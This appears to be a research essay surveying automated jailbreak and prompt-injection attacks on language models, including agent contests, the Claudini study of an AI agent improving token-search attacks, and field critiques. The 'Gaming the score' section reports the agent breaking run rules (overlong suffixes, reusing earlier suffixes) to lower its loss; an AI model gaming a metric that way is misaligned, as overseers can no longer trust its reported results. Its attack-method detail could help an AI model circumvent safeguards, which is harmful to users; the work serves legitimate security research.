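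None of these works documents a criminal using a token search on a language model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because both 2023 papers appeared in June, a month before GCG, and successful attackers have no reason to publish their methods. But criminals had little need for token searches if a readable pretext worked.

Public contests provide much more data, mainly about human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which anyone could attack AI agents in 44 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest on prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most of its scenarios,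 an attack succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, the attacker had to make an agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants broke every model. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. But the percentages depend on how many people attacked each model and how skilled they were, and a few participants contributed a large share of the successes. The rules also helped participants by letting them read the earlier conversation and telling them exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers often lack this information.

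The contest's design made token searches difficult. Participants typed their attacks into a web page and saw only the agent's responses, with the models' names replaced by random aliases. Some models, including Meta-SecAlign, had public weights, but participants couldn't tell which alias belonged to which model. Someone could still have optimised a string elsewhere and pasted it in. If few people did, the rules would be as plausible a reason as any weakness in the method. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues had a different bias. Human attackers had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's.

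Developers find these contests useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week bounty, which Reflection helps fund, on agents in commercial use. Gray Swan, which runs the contests, also offers an automated attacker called Shade that learns from experience. Dziemian and colleagues report that developers have used Shade to evaluate leading models. Much of the money for realistic testing therefore goes to people and trained attackers, even though papers on token searches keep appearing.

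### Finding one attack and measuring the worst case

An attacker needs one prompt that works, preferably quickly and discreetly. A developer who wants to know how badly a model could behave has a harder problem, because the answer depends on every possible prompt, including strings nobody would think to write. Boreiko and colleagues note that human testing has missed many unnatural but very successful attacks. The developer also has the weights, doesn't need the attack to look innocent, and can repeat a token search with the same settings after each change to the model. Repeating a test with the same people in the same state of knowledge is much harder.

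Li and colleagues included GCG even though their human attackers had no access to weights. They argue that a defence for critical uses should withstand stronger threats than it is likely to meet. An attack that criminals would never bother to run can still reveal a weakness they might later find by other means.

A token search measures a model's worst-case behavior only if it is good at finding the adversarial prompts that exist. Brute-force tests by Carlini and colleagues showed that the searches of early 2023 often missed them. Every attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. HarmBench shows that relying on one method can be misleading, since R2D2 looks robust when tested only with GCG, as does Llama 2 when tested only with TAP.

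Combining attacks gives a better estimate of a model's vulnerability, because different attacks succeed on different requests. Against DERTA, the six automated attacks together succeeded on nearly twice as many requests as GCG, the best of them. Human attackers succeeded on more requests than all six combined.

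## Experiments in which AI agents improve the attacks

A weak token search can make a model look safer than it is, and improving a search used to take weeks of expert work. In *Claudini* (March 2026, since revised), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent. On average, the agent's search programs beat all 33 published methods the team gave it. But tuning an old method's settings was enough to get about half of the improvement over the best published method.

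### The research loop

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It started with working code for the 33 methods, a list of their scores and a program for scoring new ones. Then it repeated five steps:

1. Read the existing programs, their results and its own log.
2. Propose a new search algorithm, often a variation on one it had already written.
3. Write the algorithm as a program.
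4. Run the program on a graphics card with a fixed amount of computing.
5. Look at the result and note in the log what to try next.

The agent wrote programs to produce the attack strings, never the strings themselves, and saw mainly the lowest token-forcing loss each program reached. The team borrowed the loop from Andrej Karpathy, whose "autoresearch" project had an agent repeatedly edit and test the code that trains a small language model. They thought the loop suited attack research well because the published methods were a good starting point and the loss gives a precise score after every run. People could step in if the agent got stuck or began to cheat.

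The computing limit counts arithmetic operations, so a method can't gain an advantage by doing more work in each step. Each run in the main experiment could use 10¹⁷ operations. On a model with 7 billion parameters, that is enough for about 550 steps of standard GCG, or more than ten thousand steps of a search that adjusts mixtures of tokens.

In a later run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent, experiments took 19 minutes on average, so 100 would take about 32 hours.

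### Why the targets were random

In the main experiment, the searches looked for 15 input tokens that would make a model write ten tokens chosen at random from its vocabulary. The input contained no other text.

A random token sequence is an odd target for an attack, but a good one for comparing searches. Chatbots often begin replies with "Sure, here is", so a mediocre search can succeed with that target, and a method can also gain from tricks that only help with refusals. A random sequence such as "lamp seven的 river" has no meaning to exploit and no opening that the model is already likely to produce, so a search can only do well by lowering the loss. The task also has a known solution, since 15 tokens can hold the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them, but no search found one.

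The team removed the jailbreak-specific parts of older methods to keep the comparison fair. It stripped the random search by Andriushchenko, a co-author of *Claudini*, of its handwritten template, its ready-made starting suffixes and its focus on the first word of the reply. The team warns that a method that scores poorly here isn't necessarily a poor jailbreak.

The agent ran 100 experiments, with five random targets for each model. It worked on Qwen 2.5 first, then Llama 2, then Gemma, and the team switched models whenever progress slowed.

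### How much came from tuning

Many of the older methods had only been run with the settings their inventors chose. To find out how much other settings could improve them, the team used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings by trial and error but can't change the algorithm. It tried 100 combinations for each of the 25 best methods.

The best result from all this tuning was a loss of 1.41 on Qwen 2.5. The agent beat this by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached 0.12. The pseudocode averages the loss over the target's tokens, so these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 24% and 89% per token. The chance of producing all ten tokens in a row is less than one in a million at the first loss and about 30% at the second.

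This more than tenfold difference is the study's most impressive result, but it comes from one model and the targets used for development. The team also ran the searches on new targets and on two models the agent hadn't worked on, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The table shows the average loss (lower is better).

| Search | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
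| GCG, original settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC (2024), original settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Best older method on average, original settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best older method on average, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
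| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Averaged over the five models, the best older method had a loss of 3.23 with its original settings. Tuning the older methods reduced the best average to 2.51, and the agent reduced it to 1.85. Tuning accounts for 0.72 of the total improvement of 1.38, slightly more than half. The agent's average loss is about a quarter lower than the best tuned method's.

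Better design doesn't fully explain even that remainder, because most of the agent's versions also changed only the settings. The agent had another advantage because it developed its searches on three models, while Optuna tuned the older methods on Qwen 2.5 alone. But Optuna had 25 times as many attempts, and its best settings often did much worse on new targets.

The agent's lead also varies between models, and is very large on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. On Llama 2, the agent's two best searches did no better than GCG with its original settings, and tuned GCG clearly beat them, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. Researchers developed many of the older methods on Llama 2, which may be why they do well there. On Gemma 2, ADC, a 2024 search that gradually turns mixtures of tokens into real tokens, had the lowest loss in the table. Small differences mean little,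 because results for the same search often varied by one or two points between targets.

Tuned GCG reaches 3.26, close to the 3.23 of the best untuned method from the following three years. Some of the progress reported in papers on GCG variants may therefore come from comparing a tuned new method with an untuned old one. The team asks researchers who propose new attacks to tune the older ones before comparing them.

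### The test on Meta-SecAlign

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the agent's searches on a more realistic task, a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign. This model was not used to develop the searches and had been trained to resist prompt injection. It had to carry out an ordinary instruction, such as writing a to-do list, on a text that contained the injection, a stock handwritten command to print "Hacked" followed by 20 optimised tokens.

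On the 70-billion-parameter version, the agent's version 63 succeeded on all 50 instructions and version 82 on 98% of them. On the 8-billion version, version 63 succeeded 86% of the time using a tenth of the computation. Against an open-weight OpenAI model that screens requests for safety, the best agent-made search succeeded 80% of the time, and no older search reached 50%.

The search program carried over to Meta-SecAlign, where it used the model's weights to optimise each new suffix. In the GCG paper, by contrast, the strings themselves transferred, and those made on Vicuna worked on ChatGPT. The Meta-SecAlign result does show that the agent had found a good general search, since nobody had adjusted it to the new model or the new kind of target.

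The first abstract of *Claudini* reports a 56% success rate for the best older method on the 70-billion-parameter model, and the revised abstract reports 82%. If both figures refer to the same 50 instructions, the best older method went from 28 successes to 41, and the agent's lead shrank from 22 instructions to nine. Better tuning could explain this, but neither abstract gives a reason, and the first version had already included some tuned methods in this test. The change illustrates how much a reported lead depends on the effort put into the competing methods, but the random-target results are a better guide to how much tuning contributes.

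By then, Nasr and colleagues had also broken Meta-SecAlign with readable prompts, which needed no access to its weights. Their test was harder in one respect, because the agent under attack had to carry out an action such as sending an email, while *Claudini* counts a success when the model replies with the word "Hacked". A search that can force one word may not be able to make an agent carry out several steps of an attacker's plan.

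Another limit is that the program passed token numbers directly to the model. A real attacker has to plant text in a web page or email, and the model's software then divides that text into tokens again, which can produce different tokens from those the search found. The team didn't require the tokens to stay the same after this conversion, so some of the successful suffixes might fail as text. The team also ran the 70-billion-parameter model in a compressed form that stores its weights less precisely.

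Many of the suffixes were partly readable, although nothing in the search rewarded readable text. They contained fragments of instructions to start the reply with "Hacked" or to adopt a silly voice. Boreiko and colleagues had noticed something similar on other models trained to resist attacks. This may be because such training removes the weaknesses that pure gibberish exploits.

### What the agent actually invented

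The team "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty" and describes the agent's main strategy as combining parts of published methods.

Version 63, for example, combines ADC with a technique from I-GCG (the one by Qizhang Li and colleagues) that weakens some of the paths the gradient takes back through the model. ADC improves 16 mixtures at once and averages their losses, so each mixture receives only a sixteenth of its own gradient. The agent changed this to adding the losses, and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, from 160 to 10. These two changes cancel out because 160 divided by 16 is 10, and each mixture moves as far as before for a given gradient. Version 63 therefore differs from ADC only in using a milder form of the I-GCG technique and six mixtures instead of 16, which leaves enough computing for more steps.

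The team considers the agent's methods for escaping dead ends to be its most original changes. For example, one version replaces some tokens at random when a search stops improving. These versions didn't set the records, though. The best of them reached a loss of 0.37 on Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.12 for the combination of known parts. Several of the agent's other changes failed completely, with losses above 10.

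Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. They suggest that the loop may discourage new ideas because the agent has to run a complete attack in every iteration. A person would probably stop an attack halfway, look at what went wrong and test a hunch on a smaller scale. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

### Removing the library

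If the agent mostly recombined earlier work, it should do much worse without that work. The team tested this by taking away the library of methods. With the library, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12. Without it, the best loss was 2.12, which is worse than the 1.41 that Optuna got by tuning a published method. (An appendix mentions a "GCG-only setting", so the agent probably still had GCG to build on.)

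A common complaint about the literature on GCG is that its papers are incremental. The variants do look about as weak as the critics suggest when used as finished attacks, since tuned GCG matches the best variant run with its original settings. But they gave the agent very useful parts to build on, and it would have been hard to tell in advance which ones mattered. ADC became the basis of the agent's best searches, yet with its original settings it had a slightly higher average loss than GCG, and a strict reviewer comparing the two on this test might well have rejected it.

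This result is only limited evidence that incremental papers are valuable. The experiment removed the whole library, so it doesn't show how many of the 33 methods the agent needed, and version 63 draws mainly on two. The library also contained working code with scores attached. Claude had probably read about many of these methods during training, so some of the benefit may have come from having tested implementations in one place, which the team prepared and most papers don't provide. Finally, a lower loss on random tokens matters only if someone has a use for better token searches.

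In apparent contrast, a study of defences found that starting AI agents from human researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

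The two findings can both be true. Chen and colleagues' agents searched the literature before proposing a method, so they had the published work that the *Claudini* ablation removed. They were not given a suggestion about where to start. An agent may gain a lot from years of published experiments even if an expert's starting suggestion adds nothing. The models and tasks also differ, and a newer model might lose less than Opus 4.6 did without the library.

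### Gaming the score

In the run against the safety-screening model, the agent eventually ran out of real improvements. By then it had reduced the loss from about 5.0 to 1.2. From around version 95 it found other ways to lower the number:

- It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed.
- It tried many random starting points and built the luckiest one into the program.
- It started each run from the best suffix of the previous run.
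- It tested pairs of token swaps exhaustively.

The reported loss fell to 0.03, but these versions weren't effective on new requests. The team noticed because they tested every method on examples the agent couldn't see, and they left these versions out of their main results. This run was especially easy to game because the agent developed its searches on a single request, so a suffix that happened to work on that request was enough for a good score. The team marked no versions as gaming in the random-target run, which used five targets and three models.

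Two of these tricks resemble accepted practice. Jia and colleagues' I-GCG and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search both start from a suffix that worked on an earlier request, as a real attacker would. Reusing a suffix counts as cheating here because the computing limit applies to each run separately and so excludes the computing used to find that suffix. I-GCG's low step counts also leave out this earlier computing.

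### Later agent-led research

Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *FlashRT* (April 2026), a paper on making prompt-injection searches more efficient, already mentions agents as a recent way to evaluate and improve GCG-based methods. *Claudini* has appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, and its revised version also uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team has released its code and all the attacks, so others can check the results fairly easily.

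Much of the later work applies the loop to other kinds of attack. In *AutoRISE* (2026), also from April, an agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks, and keeps or undoes each edit according to the score from three judge models. The agent receives more information than *Claudini*'s did, including the judges' reasons and the success rate of each technique. But its score comes from judges that can be wrong, whereas a token-forcing loss is exact. In July, *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) used autoresearch to find weaknesses in production AI agents. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), from November, had Claude Code build several versions of one jailbreak design from scratch. They worked about as well as the researchers' handmade version, or better, although some were less consistent than others. Claude Code never refused the work.

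Agents can therefore improve fluent attacks as well as token searches, and fluent attacks have the advantage on closed models. This weakens the case that agents will make token searches as prominent as they once were. Agents make both kinds of research easier, so researchers still need another reason to choose token searches, such as wanting a precise score or wanting to test a model whose weights they have.

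*Claudini*'s best searches need those weights because they compute gradients. Earlier work on jailbreaks had raised doubts about how much gradients help, and evidence from prompt injection adds to them. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided choices with random ones, the search did about as well on a Qwen model, and sometimes better. They suggest that the loss changes too erratically from one token to the next for the gradient to help much. Researchers could have an agent improve random searches, which need only probabilities. The agent would have to give up the design behind versions 63 and 82, which adjust mixtures of tokens, because closed chatbots don't accept mixtures as input.

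## What researchers say about their own choices

Experiments and paper counts show what researchers did, but not why. Several specialists have discussed the reasons in essays and position papers that criticise their own field. These papers are good evidence of what each writer believed and wanted others to do, but much weaker evidence of what motivated other researchers, since critics usually write because they object to what the field is doing.

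The main critics are a small group. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both of the critical papers of 2025 (Rando and colleagues in February, Nasr and colleagues in October), and Javier Rando thanks both for comments on drafts of the April essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. But Carlini and Milad Nasr helped invent GCG, so they had no obvious reason to understate its value.

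### Rando's case against jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an ICLR blog-track post, Rando compares jailbreak research to an "ImageNet competition" in which the typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to method X and shows that X′ succeeds 5% more often. Rando asks researchers to decide before they start whether a project will find a new vulnerability or only exploit an old one better.

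The essay's model of good practice is research on buffer overflows, bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory and take over a program. After a famous article explained how to exploit them, security researchers looked for new kinds of exploit rather than publishing hundreds of papers on more overflows. One new kind was return-into-libc, which runs code already on the machine so that the attacker needn't supply any. Others worked on defences such as stack canaries, values placed in memory so that an overflow can be detected when it overwrites them.

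Rando would hold jailbreak papers at major conferences to a similar standard:

- They should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust.
- They shouldn't offer another fictional scenario, another encoding or a small change that gets around a patch.
- They should explore new kinds of system, such as AI agents.

These rules allow token searches. Rando counts GCG among the important early methods because it was a fundamentally new way to attack models. The essay's main example of repetitive work is role-play, which needs no search program. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield uses GCG's token swaps, but it would still pass the first test because JBShield's developers had reported that no attack succeeded.

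Other cases, such as IRIS, are harder to classify. IRIS adds a penalty to GCG's loss and gets a higher success rate on a known weakness, as an X′ would, but the penalty came from a discovery about how models represent refusal, and the improvement is evidence that the discovery matters. Security researchers already understood why buffer overflows happened, whereas nobody knew in 2023 why some suffixes transferred. Researchers later found part of the explanation by generating thousands of GCG suffixes and comparing them.

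Rando takes the field's continued use of the original GCG as a sign that improved attacks add little, and *Claudini*'s tuning results give this some support. But people may also keep using an old attack because it is simple. Carlini makes this point about his own earlier attack on image classifiers, which was strong but slow and hard to understand. A later paper used plain gradient descent, which Carlini calls "simpler, and as a result, better". Some developers may also keep using an old attack because they want their defence to look good, and so have no reason to choose a stronger test.

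### The replies

The version of the essay on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies that Rando collected from colleagues.

The first objection is that researchers can't easily judge the impact of their own work and tend to think their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but still thinks essays like this one encourage people to reflect, and suggests talking to outsiders while planning a project. The history of token searches partly supports the objection. AutoPrompt was built to find out what BERT had learned about musicians, and its algorithm became the closest predecessor of an attack on ChatGPT.

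The second reply is that incremental work trains people and builds knowledge, which Rando largely accepts. *Claudini*'s experiment without the library suggests that minor variants can be useful to someone later. But it doesn't show that the same effort would have achieved less elsewhere, which is the comparison Rando cares about.

The third is that systems are becoming more robust. Rando accepts that they are harder to break in practice, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which outsiders can't examine properly. Some of the improvement seems to be in the models themselves. GCG succeeded much less often against Qwen3.5, whose weights are public, when reasoning was switched on, and no hidden filter was involved. Rando's warning about the worst case still applies, because a lower success rate for one attack doesn't rule out a better one.

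### Harder problems and better human attackers

In their February position paper, Rando and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to problems that have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, whereas the essay's explanation is that researchers choose the wrong projects.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to a picture produces the wrong label. For language models, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, or even of a valid attack. A user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence may get harmful output without revealing any interesting weakness. Using a language model as the judge is also a problem, because a defence that rejects every reply the judge considers unsafe will get a perfect score, even if the judge misses harmful ones.

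Rando and colleagues describe searches over tokens as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". They argue that the strongest attacks used to come from white-box optimisation, but that the best ones now often come from human experts.

Later measurements agree with the first claim: random token choices did about as well as gradient-guided ones. But a nearly random search can still be a strong attack. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison of five attacks, random search with a handwritten template had the highest success rate. For the claim about people, the position paper cites the study by Li, Han and colleagues, who declined to generalise from a comparison in which people did better.

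Rando and colleagues also discuss views opposed to their own. Some argue that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than securing an image classifier, because certain answers are unacceptable in any context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others argue that companies can surround a model with enough safeguards to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that these safeguards protect users, but warn that they also prevent outsiders from testing the system rigorously.

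The position paper advises researchers to say whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and to evaluate it accordingly. For science, it recommends formal, well-defined sub-problems. *Claudini*'s random-token task is a good example, since it needs no judge. But a problem with an exact score is also easy to turn into a competition, which the essay complained about two months later. A researcher could therefore follow the position paper's advice and write the kind of paper that the essay discourages.

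### Two accounts of how the field got here

Nasr and colleagues write that in ordinary computer security, people find the best attacks with help from programs, except in simple search problems such as guessing passwords. They describe research on image classifiers as unusual because algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far more reliably than any person could. In their account, when the same research community turned to language models, it treated them like image classifiers and built automated attacks.

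Rando and colleagues emphasise how the problem changed, while Nasr and colleagues emphasise a habit that researchers brought from work on images. Both explanations can be true, since that habit would cause trouble only if text was different. They disagree more about whether strong automated attacks are normal. If such attacks were a lucky feature of image classifiers, their weakness on text needs no special explanation, and there is no reason to expect a better algorithm to restore their old position.

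Habit is only part of the explanation. By June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and their co-authors had experimental reasons to think that a stronger text search might succeed, and GCG confirmed this within a month. Continuing to work on automated searches was then a reasonable response to the evidence, even if the researchers' background made it the natural one.

### The same complaint in 2018

The worry about score-chasing is older than any of these attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that defences for image classifiers mostly addressed "toy games" with no link to a real security problem. They found well over fifty recent papers that followed nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image x with the correct label y, and may add a change δ to

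maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here L is the classifier's loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on that size. Researchers usually scored an attack by the share of images on which the best change it found made the classifier wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to keep a change invisible, and found none. In the common example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, an attacker could simply knock the sign over. They also tested the leading defence for a set of handwritten digits by changing only the background, with no limit on how much. The digits stayed easy to read, but the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at random usually fooled it within about six tries.

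They also found it "disquieting" that one metric dominated the field, since later attacks had shown 18 defences to be weaker than reported. The metric depended on finding the worst possible change, which is computationally very hard, so a defence looked stronger than it was when the search was poor. Researchers had the same problem when they used GCG as a test.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagreed. He had helped introduce the restricted problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. The paper reports that they didn't. But in a footnote, he defends research on small changes as basic science if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks. The colleagues who defended incremental jailbreak papers in 2025 made a similar argument.

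Earlier and later critics want nearly opposite remedies. Gilmer and colleagues thought the rules for attackers were too artificial and asked for realistic attackers. Language-model researchers then adopted attackers who can type anything, and Rando and colleagues now miss the old limit on what attackers could do because it made methods comparable. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the field may instead be struggling because it has finally taken on real security problems.

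Carlini had also been asking what the research was for. The slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) list three possible aims: general robustness, worst-case robustness and robustness against practical attacks. The aim affects which attack is useful. A token search can help explore the worst case even if no criminal would run one, while a tester concerned with practical attacks might begin with a plausible email.

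The complaint that researchers favor easy scores was already familiar in 2018, so that preference alone can't explain why token searches surged in 2023 and lost standing the next year. It better explains why papers kept appearing in between.

### A single score and a shared dataset

Gilmer and colleagues thought that the number of papers using the image metric showed how "quantifiable 'rules of the game' facilitate follow-up research". An attack success rate helps in the same way, because a researcher can change one part of a method, run it again and report whether the rate rose.

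People outside research also want jailbreak scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) presents jailbreak benchmarks as a way to support deployment decisions, risk management and governance. The scores are still controversial. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) is about attack success rates and cites three other papers whose titles are critical of the usual ways of reporting or comparing them.

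The token-forcing loss gives researchers a reason to choose token searches over other attacks, because a program can calculate it exactly after every change. Success rates don't, since papers on language-model attackers report them too. Researchers had used scores like the token-forcing loss since 2019, but these became more valuable once AI agents could run experiments unattended, and *Claudini* gives this kind of score as a reason for choosing the problem. This incentive therefore fits the 2026 revival better than the earlier surge.

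Shared data makes research easier in a similar way. JailbreakBench's developers predicted that easier comparisons would cause jailbreak research to "accelerate", according to the chapter on it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) goes further by turning attacks described in published papers into working code and testing them in one framework. The paper warns that this also makes the attacks easier to misuse.

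But benchmarks can be a result of growth as well as a cause. HarmBench and JailbreakBench appeared in 2024, after the growth had begun, and HarmBench's developers were responding to the fact that nobody could compare results across existing papers. AdvBench came out in the same paper as GCG, so the dataset's effect can't be separated from the attack's. Shared material also supports research other than new attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reuses existing requests and attacks to study how a model's robustness varies with the conditions it runs under, and states that stronger attacks are not its goal.

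### Free weights and quick publication

In February 2025, Rando and colleagues noted that jailbreak researchers could work on several open-weight models with good safety training, but that few open-weight models were effective agents. This would have encouraged people to study jailbreaks even if they considered prompt injection more important.

The rival explanation is that researchers chose open-weight models carefully, so that others could repeat their experiments. Companies change closed models without notice and often patch an attack soon after someone reports it, which makes the results impossible to reproduce. Researchers who want free, convenient models will also choose open weights, so readers can't tell from the papers which motive was at work. Either motive would lead token searches to spread to agents once suitable open-weight models existed. Hofer and colleagues' work in 2026,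 which optimised injections for agents on a small Qwen model, fits that expectation, but a simpler explanation is that everyone had become more interested in agents.

There is less evidence about quick publication. Rando complains that near-identical papers keep appearing at conferences, but gives no figures on how long they take to write or whether they help anyone's career. Carlini (2024) describes a case of weak review. The security conference S&P was about to present a defence that Carlini could break by changing one line of code. After each of two fixes, another one-line change broke it again.

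This shows that a prestigious conference can accept a defence without an adequate test. It doesn't show that the authors were in a hurry, and Rando mainly complains about attacks, not defences. There may also be many similar papers because GCG has separate steps, and a newcomer can learn the subject by trying to improve one of them. A supervisor might assign that project to teach a student rather than to publish quickly.

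### Press attention and companies

Zou and colleagues mention coverage in the New York Times when they describe GCG's impact, which shows that they valued it. It is harder to tell whether the coverage drew in other researchers. Zou and colleagues also give a rival explanation, that millions of people had begun using chatbots, which would have attracted both reporters and researchers. Press attention also doesn't easily explain the technical variants of 2025 and 2026.

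Claims of practical danger may have helped less directly. Gilmer and colleagues quote papers that called tiny changes to images a major security concern without describing anyone who would use them. Gilmer's group suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead, which would have been more accurate but probably less exciting to reviewers or journalists.

Commercial interests are easier to document. For example, some of GCG's inventors helped found Gray Swan. The October 2025 paper concludes that human attackers beat automated ones, and two of its authors work at HackAPrompt, which is known for its attack contests. Others work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a security start-up. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the attacks broke the defences regardless of who benefits. But the interests are a reason to want independent comparisons of human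 and automated attacks.

The business incentive doesn't clearly favour token searches. Neither Gray Swan's public contests nor its automated attacker depends on GCG's reputation. Companies may have followed demand from developers, who need to test closed products against attacks that users might try. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 agenda that the security company Irregular wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, supports this view. It draws on more than 20 experts and ranks shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response as the most cost-effective priorities, and it lists partnerships between AI labs, security organisations and government among the most important. A company that sells security also has an interest in such a list, but that interest is in services and institutions and doesn't particularly favour attack algorithms.

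### What experts and funders asked for

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 answered. Respondents rated the areas they knew for importance (the potential to prevent severe harm) and tractability (how much $10 million over two years would achieve), each on a scale of 1 to 5. An area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

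| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |

These low ranks seem to support Rando, but only four people rated each of the last two areas. If one of the four had given jailbreak and injection defences one more point on both questions, the area would have scored 14 and tied for 37th place. The definition of importance also required more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A researcher could doubt that jailbreaks would cause that much harm and still have good reasons to study them. And O'Brien and colleagues asked what the field should do, not how respondents had picked their own last project.

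Funders viewed jailbreak research more favourably, though not every kind of it. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and marked jailbreaks as one of its favourites. Rando's essay appeared less than two weeks after applications closed, so researchers who kept working on jailbreaks that spring had some outside encouragement.

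The detailed criteria in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) are a poor fit for token searches. The funder preferred inputs that lead an agent to pursue a harmful goal competently over several steps, and was more interested in failures that nobody had tried to cause. It suggested low perplexity as one way to recognise natural inputs, which would exclude most of GCG's strings. For defences, it was most excited about methods that "don't require searching over token-space", because finding every dangerous input may become infeasible. It still accepted proposals that did search, and another of its favourite areas included work that uses a model's internals to find adversarial inputs.

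Governments also fund some of this research. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges Chinese state grants, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* acknowledges Korean ones. These acknowledgements show who paid, but not whether the funder or the researchers chose the topic. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) describes a meeting that the US National Science Foundation requested to identify research priorities for securing AI, including how to measure security at all.

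Funding may also follow attention instead of directing it. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators already knew. By 2025, evaluators of AI safety proposals had seen nearly two years of jailbreak papers, many inspired by GCG.
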